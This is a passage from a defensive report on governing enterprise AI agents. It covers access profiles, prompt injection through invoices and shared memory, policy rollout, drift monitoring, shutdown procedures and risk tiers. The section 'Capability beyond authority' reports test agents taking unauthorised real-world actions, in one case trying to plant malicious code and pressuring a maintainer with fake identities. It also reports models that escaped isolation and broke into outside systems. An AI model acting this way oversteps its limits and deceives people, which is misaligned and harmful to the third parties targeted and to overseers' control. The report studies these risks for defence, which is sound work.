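A list of permitted profile names isn't enough if employees can change what the profiles contain. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company's settings file gives a profile access to one folder, and an employee's own file adds a second folder to the same profile. Firm limits, such as a ban on reading certain files, belong in a separate set of requirements that employees can't override.

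Those requirements also have to reach the laptop. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as of June 2026 Codex could download them from OpenAI's servers and keep a signed copy. If the download failed and it had no valid copy, Codex failed open, running without the requirements. A company can avoid this by using its device management software to install the requirements on each machine. Snowflake's *Managed settings* describes a stricter design, in which Snowflake's desktop agent denies actions by default when the central policy file is malformed or unreadable.

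#### Temporary extra access

Some tasks turn out to need more access than their profile allows; for example, the coding agent might trace a fault to a second repository. OpenAI advises pausing the task and asking for a decision, since silently widening access defeats the purpose of the limit and a flat refusal pushes people to work around it.

The agent can explain what it needs but can't grant its own request. The decision comes from a person or a fixed rule. The extra access covers only the second repository and expires automatically, perhaps at the end of the afternoon. The log records who asked, why, and who approved. OpenAI also recommends reassessing the task afterwards, because an agent that needed an extra repository may no longer be doing exactly the work it was given.

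#### The pull toward the broadest profile

Familusi and colleagues warn that teams drift toward the broadest profile unless the company controls who may use each one. Builders have an incentive to choose broad profiles, because a profile that is too narrow causes failures they notice the same day, but excess access causes no trouble until an attack or a serious mistake.

The central team is also tempted to grant too much access. If five teams each ask for one more destination, adding all five to a shared profile is less work than maintaining five profiles, but every agent using that profile can then reach all five. The retailer could compare what each profile allows with what its agents used over the past three months, and remove the unused access. This would also remove access needed only at the end of the year, so teams need to be able to get temporary access quickly.

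### Untrusted input, sensitive data and a way out

Merging profiles can also give an agent the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, sensitive data and external communication. The refund agent already has all three. An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice to look up other customers and include their details in the reply. The sandbox and the network rule wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be using its approved database tool and email connector.

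The retailer can break this path at any of three points, each with its own cost.

| What the retailer removes | How | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Staff type in the order number and the amount, and the agent never reads the invoice | Most of the time the agent saves |
| Sensitive data | The lookup tool returns only the current customer's orders | Comparisons between customers, which can reveal fraud |
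| External communication | The agent picks a standard reply, and the mail system sends it to the address on the order | Replies written for the individual case |

Restricting the lookup is probably the best choice for the retailer, because most refunds don't require other customers' records. An agent that reads untrusted input and has access to the payment tool could still issue wrongful refunds, so the retailer also has to keep the limits on money.

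A less drastic way to handle untrusted input is to have a second agent read the invoice and pass on only selected facts. Anthropic notes that this can isolate untrusted content but opens a new route for prompt injection if the main agent trusts the second agent's output more than it would trust the original. If software accepts only a valid order number and an amount from the second agent, there is no room for an instruction, but a free-text field for the customer's reason could contain one.

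A reviewer who checks components one at a time would miss this path, because the invoice reader, the database tool and the email connector could each pass a security scan. OpenAI therefore recommends reviewing capabilities both alone and in combination.

Reviewing every combination of tools by hand quickly becomes impractical, since 30 tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. It is much easier to label each tool once, according to whether it brings in untrusted text, exposes sensitive data or sends anything out, and have software flag any profile whose tools together carry all three labels. Some tools need more than one label, such as an email connector that brings in strangers' text from a mailbox and also sends messages.

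The labels can still miss a combination spread across several agents. Suppose one agent reads invoices and saves notes about them in a shared folder, and another reads the notes, has access to customer records and sends email. The first agent can't send anything and the second never opens an invoice, but text hidden in an invoice could reach the second agent through the notes. An agent's long-term memory can connect separate sessions in the same way, and Anthropic warns that the agent loads any malicious text stored there each time it starts. Familusi and colleagues therefore want companies to keep modelling how inputs, tools and permissions connect as they change. Software could start by treating any folder or memory that holds text from strangers as untrusted input for every agent that reads it.

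### Capability beyond authority

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents can take serious unauthorised actions without leaving their sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing seven models on a difficult cybersecurity challenge set in simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

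Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, which occurred in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about 21%. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% figure is a poor guide to how often such behavior would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

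The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. Faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although similar behavior occurred in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to approach real people. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

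Even so, the case shows that a sandbox guarantees little by itself. No agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. Bhushan calls the case an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. Containment failures also happened that summer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models got around isolation controls during internal tests in July and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security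 efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment had left the models with internet access.

AISI's agents acted between July 25 and July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Its teams will also have to justify internet access each time.

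A short list of approved download sites would have prevented some of the 19 actions, but perhaps not the attempt on the software project, which took place on GitHub. Developers use GitHub both to download code and to propose changes to other people's projects. An agent that needs it only for downloads should have read-only access, which a list of domains can't enforce.

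## Applying and maintaining the baseline across thousands of agents

An engineer could put one refund agent behind a gateway, give it a sandbox and set its limits by hand in an afternoon. But if the retailer runs 10,000 agents, most of them built by employees outside the IT department, a central team can't configure each one by hand, and again whenever a rule changes. The team has to write each control once, deploy it to every agent, and detect which agents didn't receive it.

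### How a rule reaches every agent

Familusi and colleagues recommend writing limits as versioned code, which means keeping the rules in text files in a shared repository. To change the refund limit, an engineer edits one line and a second person approves the edit. Software then tests the new version, for example by checking that a $4,000 refund is still blocked, and sends it to every gateway and sandbox. The repository records who made each change and keeps the old versions, so the team can restore a previous limit.

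Each gateway and sandbox should report which policy version it is using, because updates don't arrive everywhere at once. A laptop that has been offline for a week still has last week's rules. Familusi and colleagues want enforcement to fail closed when software can't verify the source of its policy. Applied strictly, this rule could stop all 10,000 agents whenever the policy repository went offline. A reasonable compromise is to let each machine use a signed copy of the policy for a limited time, perhaps a day.

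Rules also have to cover agents that nobody has built yet. Microsoft handles this with environments, separate workspaces in Power Platform, its tools for building apps and agents with little code. An administrator puts environments into a group and publishes rules to the group. Microsoft says each rule then applies in every environment in the group, where the setting becomes read-only. An agent built there inherits the rule even if its builder doesn't know about it. Microsoft also uses groups to set sharing limits on employees' personal environments before the employees build anything.

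An environment can belong to only one group, and groups can't contain other groups. This prevents two groups from imposing conflicting rules, but a company may need many groups. If the retailer wanted different rules for each combination of three environment types and four levels of data confidentiality, it would need 12 groups.

Not every inherited rule changes what existing agents can do. Microsoft applies its sharing limits when someone tries to share an agent, starting up to an hour after an administrator sets them. People who already have access keep it, although nobody can share the agent further until it complies. A dashboard could therefore correctly show the limit in force everywhere while hundreds of people still had the access it was meant to prevent. By contrast, Pentyala (2026) reports that a rule on channels, the places where people can talk to an agent, also blocks already-published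 agents, and that builders can't bypass it through code.

Approved templates are another way to pass on settings. Familusi and colleagues propose creating every sandbox from a template that already contains the right capability profile, and Entra's blueprints do something similar for agent identities. How far a template can be trusted depends on who can create one. Redmond (2026) reported in October, in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, that an upcoming Entra setting allowing ordinary users to create blueprints would be on by default. A company that treats a blueprint as a sign of approval should turn that setting off.

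Rules can also be attached to the data agents use. At Microsoft, the administrator of a workspace such as a SharePoint site chooses a default confidentiality label, so one decision covers many files and the agents that use them. A wrong label affects them all, so Microsoft's software scans for sensitive information that lacks proper protection and alerts the governance team.

### The agents a rule misses

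Suppose a company with 500,000 agents, roughly the number Microsoft reports, applies a control to 99% of them. That leaves 5,000 without it. Cutting that to 50 would require 99.99% coverage.

The 5,000 are unlikely to be a random sample, because a control is most likely to miss agents on laptops and on platforms that the company hasn't connected to its registry. Other controls often miss the same agents, so an attacker who finds one may face few obstacles.

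More agents have gaps if different controls miss different agents. Suppose each of the seven core controls covers 99% of the fleet. If all seven miss the same agents, 5,000 agents have a gap. If each control misses agents independently, about 34,000 do. A dashboard for each control would show 99% in both cases, so the company has to count how many agents have all seven controls.

Coverage figures also depend on knowing how many agents exist. If the registry in this example lists 500,000 agents but misses another 50,000, the control covers 495,000 of 550,000, or 90%. This gap does less damage if the payment service accepts calls only from the gateway, because an agent without the refund limit then can't issue refunds.

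### Rolling out a new rule

Because a baseline rule applies to every agent, even a small error rate can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Suppose the retailer's 10,000 agents each make 200 tool calls a day, or two million in total, and almost all are legitimate. A new rule that wrongly denies 0.1% of them blocks 2,000 legitimate calls a day. If staff need five minutes to resolve each one, that adds 167 hours of work a day, enough for 21 full-time employees.

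For users, the error rate per task is higher than the rate per call. If a typical task takes 20 calls and the errors are spread evenly, about 2% of tasks run into a wrongful denial. Real attacks are also rare. With 20 a day, a rule that caught them all would still be wrong in 99% of its denials, and staff would soon stop reading the alerts.

The retailer can find most of these errors before they stop any work. Suppose it wants to prohibit agents from sending documents marked confidential outside the company.

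1. **Report only.** The rule runs on real traffic but only records its decisions, an option that Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes for access policies.
2. **Measure.** Staff read a sample of the recorded calls and decide which were legitimate. They might find that most came from an agent that sends contracts to the company's law firm. The team permits that recipient and measures again.
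3. **Enforce for a subset.** The rule starts blocking calls from perhaps 5% of the agents in each class, while staff watch for complaints and failed tasks.
4. **Enforce for all.** The team extends the rule in steps and keeps the previous version ready.

With two million calls a day, a few days of report-only data would be enough to estimate the rule's overall error rate, but they wouldn't reveal problems with work that happens only at certain times. For example, a rule tested in June could still block the agent that sends the year-end accounts to the auditors. The team can look for such agents in last year's logs or ask the agents' owners.

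Report-only mode also can't show what an agent does after a denial, because the agent never receives one. It might stop, retry repeatedly or find another way to do the same thing. This is the main reason to enforce the rule on a small group first. The group should be chosen at random from each class, because teams that volunteer probably have simpler agents and more patience.

A rule in report-only mode protects nobody, so it needs a date by which the team will enforce or abandon it. Some rules should skip the trial. If the security team learns that a component is stealing passwords, it should block that component everywhere at once, even if some tasks break.

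Companies can also make a check permanently stricter in higher-risk zones. *Control 2.1*, a guide to configuring Microsoft's managed environments, sets one automated code check to off in the lowest-risk zone, to warn in the middle zone, and to block in the highest-risk zone, so the check is a gate only in the highest-risk zone.

#### When the central rule is wrong

A typing error in a central rule affects every agent, usually within minutes, while an error in a separately configured agent affects only that one. If someone enters a refund limit of $20 instead of $200, every refund agent starts refusing refunds to ordinary customers. A limit of $2,000 would be more dangerous because nobody would complain. Report-only mode would miss it too, since it records the calls a rule would deny, and this rule allows refunds it should deny. Testing the rule with calls that it must deny is a better safeguard.

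Central identities carry the same risk, since disabling an Entra blueprint stops all its agents. Deleting a blueprint also deletes its agents' identities, so Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* advises administrators to disable it first if anyone might still be using it. They can then re-enable it if something important stops working.

The retailer can limit such failures by keeping a separate rule file for each class of agent, so that a mistake in the refund rules doesn't stop the coding agents. It also needs a quick way to restore an earlier version of the rules without relying on the system that just failed. This method should restore only versions the company has already approved. Otherwise, a builder with a deadline could claim an emergency and remove the limit.

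### How Microsoft manages its own agents

Microsoft's IT organisation has described its methods in more detail than most companies, though mainly to showcase products it sells. Powers and colleagues divide Power Platform environments into two broad kinds. Employees can get a personal environment without a review, but it has one owner, allows no sharing and blocks certain actions. Teams have to request the environments meant for larger projects, which come with more policies and compliance reviews. Software groups the environments by type, data label and other metadata, and a group's risk level determines which rules apply.

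#### Owners and orphans

Microsoft's general policy requires every agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and calls for deleting agents that have no owner or break the rules. In practice, the requirements depend on where the agent was built. The table shows some of the cases Powers and colleagues listed in April 2026.

| Where the agent was built | Does Microsoft enforce ownership? | When the agent goes | How |
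|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Builder, without files or actions | No, because a takeover would do little harm | When it has no owner | Agent 365 rules, still to be decided |
| Agent Builder, with embedded content | Yes, with a second owner named when it is shared | When it has no owner | Agent 365 rules and custom tools |
| Copilot Studio, personal environment | Yes | When the owner leaves and Microsoft deletes the environment | Custom tools |
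| Copilot Studio, custom environment | Yes | When the environment no longer meets its requirements | Rules for the environment |

A custom environment stays in use only while it complies and its owners keep confirming that it does, which is called attestation. Microsoft therefore doesn't have to ask about each agent inside it.

Assigning a second owner to each agent greatly reduces the number of orphaned agents. Suppose 10% of owners leave a company each year. If 500,000 agents have one owner each, 50,000 become orphans within a year. If each agent has two owners who leave independently, only about 5,000 become orphans, even if nobody replaces the first owner to leave. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the two owners often work on the same team and may leave in the same reorganisation.

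Deleting an orphaned agent is sensible if it helped only the person who left, but other people may depend on it. Microsoft's admin center can also reassign the agent to the former owner's manager. This rule covers only agents made with Agent Builder, and Pentyala (2026) notes that it can't assign a new owner if the directory lists no manager. Even when reassignment works, the new owner may know nothing about the agent. The company should ask them to confirm within a few weeks that they want it, and disable the agent if they don't answer.

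Agents can also fall out of use while their owners stay. *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs* (Bradley, 2026) describes an Entra policy that notifies owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. Companies can't change these periods, but they can exclude particular agents. The retailer would have to exclude an agent that handles only Christmas returns. If the agent's last task was in mid-January, the policy would disable it in mid-April, and the staff might not find out until December. Microsoft doesn't recommend the policy for production work while it is in preview, but Bradley advises companies to turn it on after checking for seasonal agents and missing owners.

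#### Bulk actions and the rules engine

In *RM481518* (2025), an entry on its public roadmap, Microsoft promised rules that would automatically block risky agents, delete inactive ones and reassign ownerless ones. The entry is now marked "Launched". But Microsoft told administrators in *MC1308854* (2026), a notice from May, that the release only let them run bulk actions on demand and that rule-based automation would come later.

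Microsoft's documentation lists two such actions: installing Microsoft's own agents for all users and reassigning ownerless ones. The administrator sees a list of affected agents before anything changes. This review could catch a badly written rule, but it also means nothing happens until someone starts the action. Powers and colleagues likewise wrote in April that a rules engine "will be used" for ownerless agents and other tasks.

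#### A deadline instead of a gate

Professional developers at Microsoft register new agents in the company's system for tracking software projects. The system compares each agent's data with company policies. An agent can exist without meeting every policy until its 14-day deadline.

The 14-day delay is harmless for a missing description or cost code. But a deadline would be a poor way to enforce a spending limit, since an agent that makes 200 calls a day could make 2,800 before it expires. Some agents would also always be out of compliance, about 470 on any given day if 1,000 new agents arrive each month and all take the full 14 days. Microsoft's more powerful agents, by contrast, face an actual gate because they go through reviews before wide release.

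Microsoft tracks how quickly teams get agents enabled, how quickly they renew them, how many agents comply, and how long it takes to fix those that don't. It hasn't published any of these figures. In its experience, agents mostly drop out of compliance when it introduces new policies, measures or deadlines. A sudden fall in compliance may therefore mean only that the rules have changed. The retailer could avoid confusion by reporting compliance with new rules separately from compliance with last month's.

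#### What remains unfinished

The April slides compare Microsoft's current tools with those it wants. Currently, agent policies are marked "N/A", several lifecycle tasks depend on custom tools, and monitoring has "partial blind spots". In an undated guide from Agent 365's early access period, Microsoft still listed quarantining agents and defining policy templates as planned features.

As of August, Microsoft still described lifecycle support, risk signals and automation as evolving, according to Redmond Channel Partner. A continuously updated view of each agent's risk entered preview in November. Part of the difficulty is organisational. Garima Tiwari, a Microsoft product manager, had expected the technology to be the hardest part, but found it harder to get the IT, security, identity, product and business teams to meet weekly and make decisions from the same facts.

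Even the company that sells the tools still relies on custom software and on administrators who start bulk actions manually. A company with fewer engineers should probably begin with rules that its platforms already enforce through inheritance, and be wary of plans that depend on a future rules engine.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in an agent's tools, data access or behavior after its approval, and it can happen within days. Changes to tools and access are easier to catch than changes in behavior because software can compare the approved record with what it finds on the agent's server and in the logs. If a refund agent has gained a connection to the personnel database, it no longer matches its record, and the gateway can block the connection until someone approves it.

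Changes in behavior are harder to judge because every action may be permitted. Familusi and colleagues describe a coding agent assigned to update one software package. After a test fails, the agent starts reading the code of the company's sign-in service. Each step would be acceptable in some other task, so a reviewer has to follow the whole run to see the problem. Familusi and colleagues recommend watching for changes in data access, tools, destinations and resource use that are unexpected given the agent's purpose and normal pattern.

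Such a monitor should usually raise an alert rather than block the agent, because unusual activity can be legitimate. The refund agent, for example, will look up far more orders than usual in the week after Christmas. If the monitor checks each of the retailer's 10,000 agents once a day and wrongly flags 1%, staff get 100 false alerts daily. They could first review alerts about agents that handle money or customer data.

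If the monitor compares each week only with the one before, it will miss slow changes. An agent that reads 5% more customer records every week will be reading more than 12 times as many after a year. The company should therefore also compare the agent's current behavior with its behavior at the time of approval.

### Exceptions that expire

An agent sometimes needs an exception to the baseline. For example, a supplier's old system might accept only a permanent password, which the baseline prohibits. Refusing every such request encourages workarounds, but an exception with no end date leaves a security gap that people may forget to close.

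In the Agent Baseline, the registry records each exception with an accountable owner and an expiry date. A useful record would also include the rule being waived, the exact version of the agent, the reason, and any extra limit that applies while the exception lasts. For the old supplier system, that limit might be a proxy that allows only two kinds of request. Someone other than the builder has to grant the exception, because a rule that builders can waive for themselves isn't mandatory.

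An exception's expiry date works only if software enforces it. An email reminder leaves the exception in place when the owner ignores it or has left the company. *Control 2.26*, a guide to governing agents' identities in Entra, applies enforced expiry to ordinary access as well. Outside the lowest-risk zone, an agent's access expires after a set period, and renewal requires a person's approval and a written business reason.

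Automatic expiry can cause an outage if hundreds of exceptions end on the same day, such as December 31. The retailer can spread the expiry dates over the year and warn owners a few weeks ahead. It should also count the exceptions to each rule. If 500 of its 10,000 agents need an exception to the same rule, the rule probably doesn't suit their work, and the central team should change it or create a separate class for those agents.

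### Stopping agents and revoking their access

Suppose the retailer discovers that a refund agent is paying a fraudster. An engineer stops the program, but the payments may continue because queued jobs can start a new copy of the agent, and a token that the agent passed to another agent still works. Halting a task, cancelling its access and blocking new work are separate operations.

| Operation | What it ends | What can continue |
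|---|---|---|
| Halting the task | The running program | Queued jobs, and tokens in use elsewhere |
| Revoking access | Tokens, permissions and open sessions | The program itself, which can still change files in its sandbox |
| Blocking new work | Queued and scheduled jobs | Tasks that have already started |

Familusi and colleagues suggest blocking new work first. The response team then stops the tasks in progress and cancels their access, following the record of which agent passed authority to which. It also has to save a copy of the agent's workspace before an automatic reset destroys the evidence.

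How quickly the retailer must cut off an agent's access depends on the worst case. An agent that can refund $200 every two seconds could cost the retailer $100 a second. If the retailer had no daily cap and could accept a loss of $10,000, it would have to do so within 100 seconds. People rarely react that quickly at night, so software needs the authority to stop the agent without human approval.

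Entra checks access policies only when an agent requests a token, so a new block doesn't cancel the tokens the agent already holds. Microsoft is giving Entra identities to agents on other companies' platforms, which will let administrators revoke access there too, but not access through a password stored outside Entra.

A full stop also interrupts legitimate work, so Familusi and colleagues treat it as the last of several responses. For a mild problem, it may be enough to deny the action and explain the approved route. For a more serious one, the company can let the agent keep working with less authority, for example by lowering its refund limit to $20 until a person has reviewed the case. If an agent keeps ignoring denials, the team has reason to respond more strongly.

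#### Blocking a component everywhere

Sometimes the danger is in a component that many agents share. Suppose 400 agents use the same skill for reading invoices, and someone has added a line to it that copies customers' addresses to an outside server. Stopping only the agent that triggered the alert would leave 399 others using the altered skill.

The retailer first searches its component records for every agent, release and waiting job that uses the skill. It then blocks the skill wherever agents load components, so that no one can reinstall it from a folder. Blocking only the bad file's hash isn't enough, because changing a single character produces a different hash. A gate that loads only approved files rejects the altered copy because it was never on the list. If someone approved the bad version by mistake, the retailer also has to remove it from that list.

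Quarantine leaves 400 agents without a skill they may need. Some can return to the previous version if it is safe. Others need the manual fallback the company recorded at registration, and the support team may have to read invoices itself for a few days. Familusi and colleagues want companies to rehearse the whole procedure before an incident. The retailer could put a harmless test skill on a few hundred agents, block it centrally, and measure how long it takes before none of them can load it.

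## How low-risk agents are approved quickly

Once software applies the baseline controls to every agent, people don't have to review them all in equal depth. Each agent already has its own identity, fixed limits and a log, so reviewers can concentrate on the agents that could still do serious harm within those limits. Companies find these agents by sorting all agents into risk tiers, which determine how deeply reviewers examine each agent before release. A company assigns the tier by applying a rule to certain facts it collects about the agent.

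### A complete rule

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, set out the whole procedure, including the arithmetic. A reviewer scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as its autonomy, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and the reversibility of its actions. For action authority, an agent scores 1 if it only reads or advises, 2 if it creates or changes content, and 3 if it can carry out whole transactions. The scores determine the tier:

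- High risk: at least one score is 3, or the agent is so autonomous that its user can only watch.
- Medium risk: the highest score is 2.
- Low risk: all twelve scores are 1.

The rule also sets an average score of 1.5 as the threshold between low and medium risk, but the average never changes the result. It can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier. Apart from adjustments for autonomy, an agent's highest score determines its tier.

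A single serious risk can put an agent in the high tier even if its average score is low. In one of ARC's examples, a decision support tool averages only 1.42, but its access to regulated data puts it in the high tier.

However, very few agents qualify as low-risk. Liu and colleagues rate four of seven typical agents as high risk, three as medium and none as low. Even a code completion tool that has no effect until a developer accepts its suggestion is rated medium. If each of the twelve scores independently had an 80% chance of being 1, only about 7% of agents would reach the low tier. A company that wants to approve most simple agents quickly needs fewer questions or a more tolerant rule.

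ARC's low tier requires documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. The medium tier adds limits on behavior, closer monitoring and a way to stop the agent. The high tier adds outside validation and regulatory reporting, and may require board approval. Requiring a way to stop agents only from the medium tier up seems unwise, because some agents will end up in the wrong tier and the company has to be able to stop those too.

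### Microsoft's four outcomes

Microsoft's IT organisation assesses agents in six areas, which Powers and colleagues listed in April 2026.

| Area | Facts that Microsoft considers |
|---|---|
| Data | Its confidentiality, storage and reach, and whether it includes customer content |
| Compliance | Legal, privacy and regulatory review |
| Security | Trust in the publisher, the sign-in method, and whether the company could detect and block the agent |
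| Identity | The owner, the reach of the agent's permissions, and whether it acts as its user or its maker |
| Responsible AI | Sensitive or external uses, and anything that calls for human review |
| Actions | Reading or writing, actions outside the company's own systems, and autonomy |

The assessment has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Green | The agent gets automatic approval |
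| Yellow | The agent goes live while the review is under way |
| Amber | The agent goes live only after review and approval |
| Red | The agent needs a high-risk exception |

The slides don't include the rule that turns the facts into a color, so outsiders can't tell whether one bad answer is enough, as it is in ARC.

Under the yellow outcome, people can use an agent before its review is finished. This is reasonable if the company can undo whatever goes wrong in the meantime and can detect and block the agent, since otherwise a refusal would have little effect. Yellow would be a poor choice for an agent that emails customer data to other companies.

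The slides also describe how Microsoft reviews custom apps, which it wants to handle in the same process as agents. The builder fills in an intake form, and reviewers check security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, reading the code when necessary. Microsoft then releases the app only to the group that needs it. Apps from other companies are off by default and need both Microsoft certification and procurement approval.

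#### The matrix by building tool

Microsoft also sets the depth of review by the tool that employees use to build an agent.

| Building tool | What the agent can do | Who can get it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharePoint's agent builder | Answer questions from the SharePoint environment where someone created it | People with a link, or users in SharePoint and Teams chats | None |
| Agent Builder in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Answer questions from SharePoint, websites and preapproved data connectors | Its maker, or people with a link | None |
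| Copilot Studio | Read or write through connectors | Up to 10 people, or everyone through the company catalogue | For the catalogue: security, privacy, accessibility, responsible AI, and a check specific to the environment |
| Microsoft Foundry | Call other systems' programming interfaces | Users of Teams or the catalogue | The same as for Copilot Studio's catalogue agents |

Microsoft calls the agents in the first two rows "knowledge-only". Its IT staff will take one down on request but don't check it beforehand.

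The building tool is a good basis for judging an agent's risk because software enforces the tool's limits. An employee can't add a payment action in SharePoint's agent builder, whatever they write on a form. The matrix is less strict about agents with small audiences. It lists reviews only for custom agents that go into the catalogue or Teams, so an agent that can change records for ten colleagues seems to avoid them, although its environment may have been reviewed separately.

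### Tiers for changes and for single actions

Microsoft's colors apply to the release of an agent. AWS has published one set of tiers for later changes to an agent, in *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, and another for an agent's individual actions.

| Tier | Kind of change | What AWS requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Minor wording changes in the instructions, logging settings | Automated tests |
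| 2, medium | New tool connections, restructured instructions, different model settings | Automated tests and peer review |
| 3, high | More autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model, changes to guardrails | Automated tests and approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

Automated tests run first, so reviewers spend no time on changes that fail them. The tests include security scans and checks that the agent still behaves as it did before. If quality falls below a threshold after release, software restores the previous version. AWS recommends testing this rollback process every quarter.

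Tier 1 assumes that minor wording changes can't materially alter an agent's behavior, which isn't a safe assumption. For example, deleting "only" from "refund only orders that you have looked up" removes the restriction. The automated tests would catch this change only if one of them checked for a refund without a lookup.

AWS also suggests that low-risk changes could get automatic approval when an approver doesn't respond in time. Tier 1 changes don't need a human approver, so this could affect only changes that someone had chosen to send to a person. If that person didn't respond, the gate would delay the change but not block it.

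AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* bases the oversight of each action on its impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone and notifies an operator of medium-risk ones. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. If the approver is unavailable, the request goes to someone else or falls back to a safe default, such as not paying a refund. AWS recommends writing these tiers as Cedar policies so that the gateway enforces them.

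GitLab, a software development platform, has a simpler scheme in beta. *Agent tool governance* classes every tool as read, write or delete, and administrators decide whether agents can use it freely, must ask first, or can't use it. GitLab added this because an agent approved for a project could use all of its tools, including destructive ones. The three classes are easy to apply, but they ignore the size of an action, so refunds of $5 and $5,000 would both count as writes.

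A case study published by IMDA describes how the drug maker MSD sorts agents into five levels based on what they may do, what data they use and how closely people supervise them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, and those in the middle go through the company's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels get a review of how they fit the company's systems, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building policy enforcement into its gateway and won't allow higher levels of autonomy until that is in place. Waiting makes sense because even a thorough review can't stop an agent that misbehaves after release.

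### The refund agent in four versions

Suppose the retailer's support team releases the refund agent in stages. The colors in the table are estimates, since Microsoft hasn't published its rule.

| Version | Fact that changes | Microsoft's outcome | AWS's tier for the change | ARC's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices and summarises them for staff | – | Green | – | Medium |
| Drafts refunds for staff to issue | It writes as well as reads | Yellow | 2 or 3 | Medium |
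| Issues refunds itself | Nobody decides before the money moves | Amber | 3 | High |
| Emails customers | Information leaves the company | Amber or red | 3 | High |

The first version shows staff only invoices they can already open. Hidden text in an invoice might produce a false summary, but a person still makes every decision. ARC rates this version medium-risk because the invoices are confidential. If the retailer treats the customer details in the invoices as regulated data, the agent is high-risk from the start.

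The second version can write drafts to the payment system. Staff can delete a bad draft, so the retailer could reasonably let them use the agent during the review. The agent's tier under AWS's scheme depends on whether a payment tool counts as a new tool or a new category of tool, and AWS doesn't define the difference.

The third version could have the same model and tools as the second, so the retailer can't determine the tier from a list of the agent's components. The main difference is that the third version sends refunds without staff approval. Applied literally, AWS's action tiers would require a person to approve every refund because payments are irreversible, which would turn the agent back into the second version. The retailer can instead let the agent issue small refunds within the $200 limit and the daily cap, and send larger ones to staff. The amber review should then focus on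 whether those limits work.

The fourth version can send information outside the company. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes things or communicates externally. These resemble the lethal trifecta, except that the third property also includes changes. The refund agent therefore breaks Meta's rule by the third version at the latest, but completes the trifecta only when it starts sending email.

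The fourth version should be amber if the agent can look up only the current customer's records, but red is more appropriate if it can search all customers' records. Both cases get the same tier under ARC because the agent is already in the highest one.

A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which quotes Meta's rule, labels any two of the three properties "Safe". That is too permissive for automatic approval, because an agent with private data and an email connector could send the wrong file to the wrong person even without an attacker.

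### When builders describe their own agents

Many of the facts behind a tier come from the person who wants the agent approved. *Maker guide*, part of a template for financial firms, shows how much can depend on this. Builders answer six questions about whether the agent will:

- move money
- deal with customers or other outsiders
- act without a human checkpoint or routine monitoring
- handle customers' nonpublic personal information
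- handle confidential information that could affect markets
- send data across borders

If the builder answers "yes" or "not sure" to any of the six questions, the request leaves the fast path. A request on the fast path needs approval only from a sponsor, usually the builder's manager. The sponsor sees the agent's purpose, its audience and the builder's six "no" answers. *Sponsor Cheat Sheet* estimates that the approval takes about two minutes. If nobody responds, the template denies the request by default on day 11, which is safer than approving it.

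*Maker guide* lists common mistakes, such as answering "no" in the hope of a faster route, or choosing "just me" as the audience while planning to share the agent. A manager is unlikely to catch either mistake in two minutes.

Even careful people can score an agent incorrectly. ARC gives its example transaction agent, which executes purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Under ARC's definitions, full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, which would move the agent from medium to high risk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that subjective scoring is one of the framework's main limitations.

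Reversibility is easy to misjudge too. The automation company Dayos, another of IMDA's case studies, lets an agent handle 60% of its internal IT tickets without an engineer. These include password resets and access requests, which Dayos considers fully reversible. But if an attacker tricks the agent into resetting someone's password and then reads that person's files, resetting the password again doesn't undo the leak. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which may be too late to prevent the harm.

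The best remedy is to have software collect as many facts as possible. It can read an agent's tools, permissions and sharing settings directly, so the builder only has to supply the agent's purpose and planned audience. Later, the software can compare that audience with the people who actually have access.

Random checks can show how often the rule fails. If 8,000 of the retailer's agents had automatic approval and 2% of them, or 160, were in the wrong tier, a check of 400 would find about eight. The other 152 or so would stay in the wrong tier, but the retailer would know its approximate error rate and which questions builders get wrong.

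### Read-only agents can still disclose data

Microsoft treats simple agents that only read and present data as low-risk because their access depends on their creators' access, so existing data controls can keep them from exposing too much data. Microsoft argues elsewhere that agents expose existing access problems faster rather than creating new ones.

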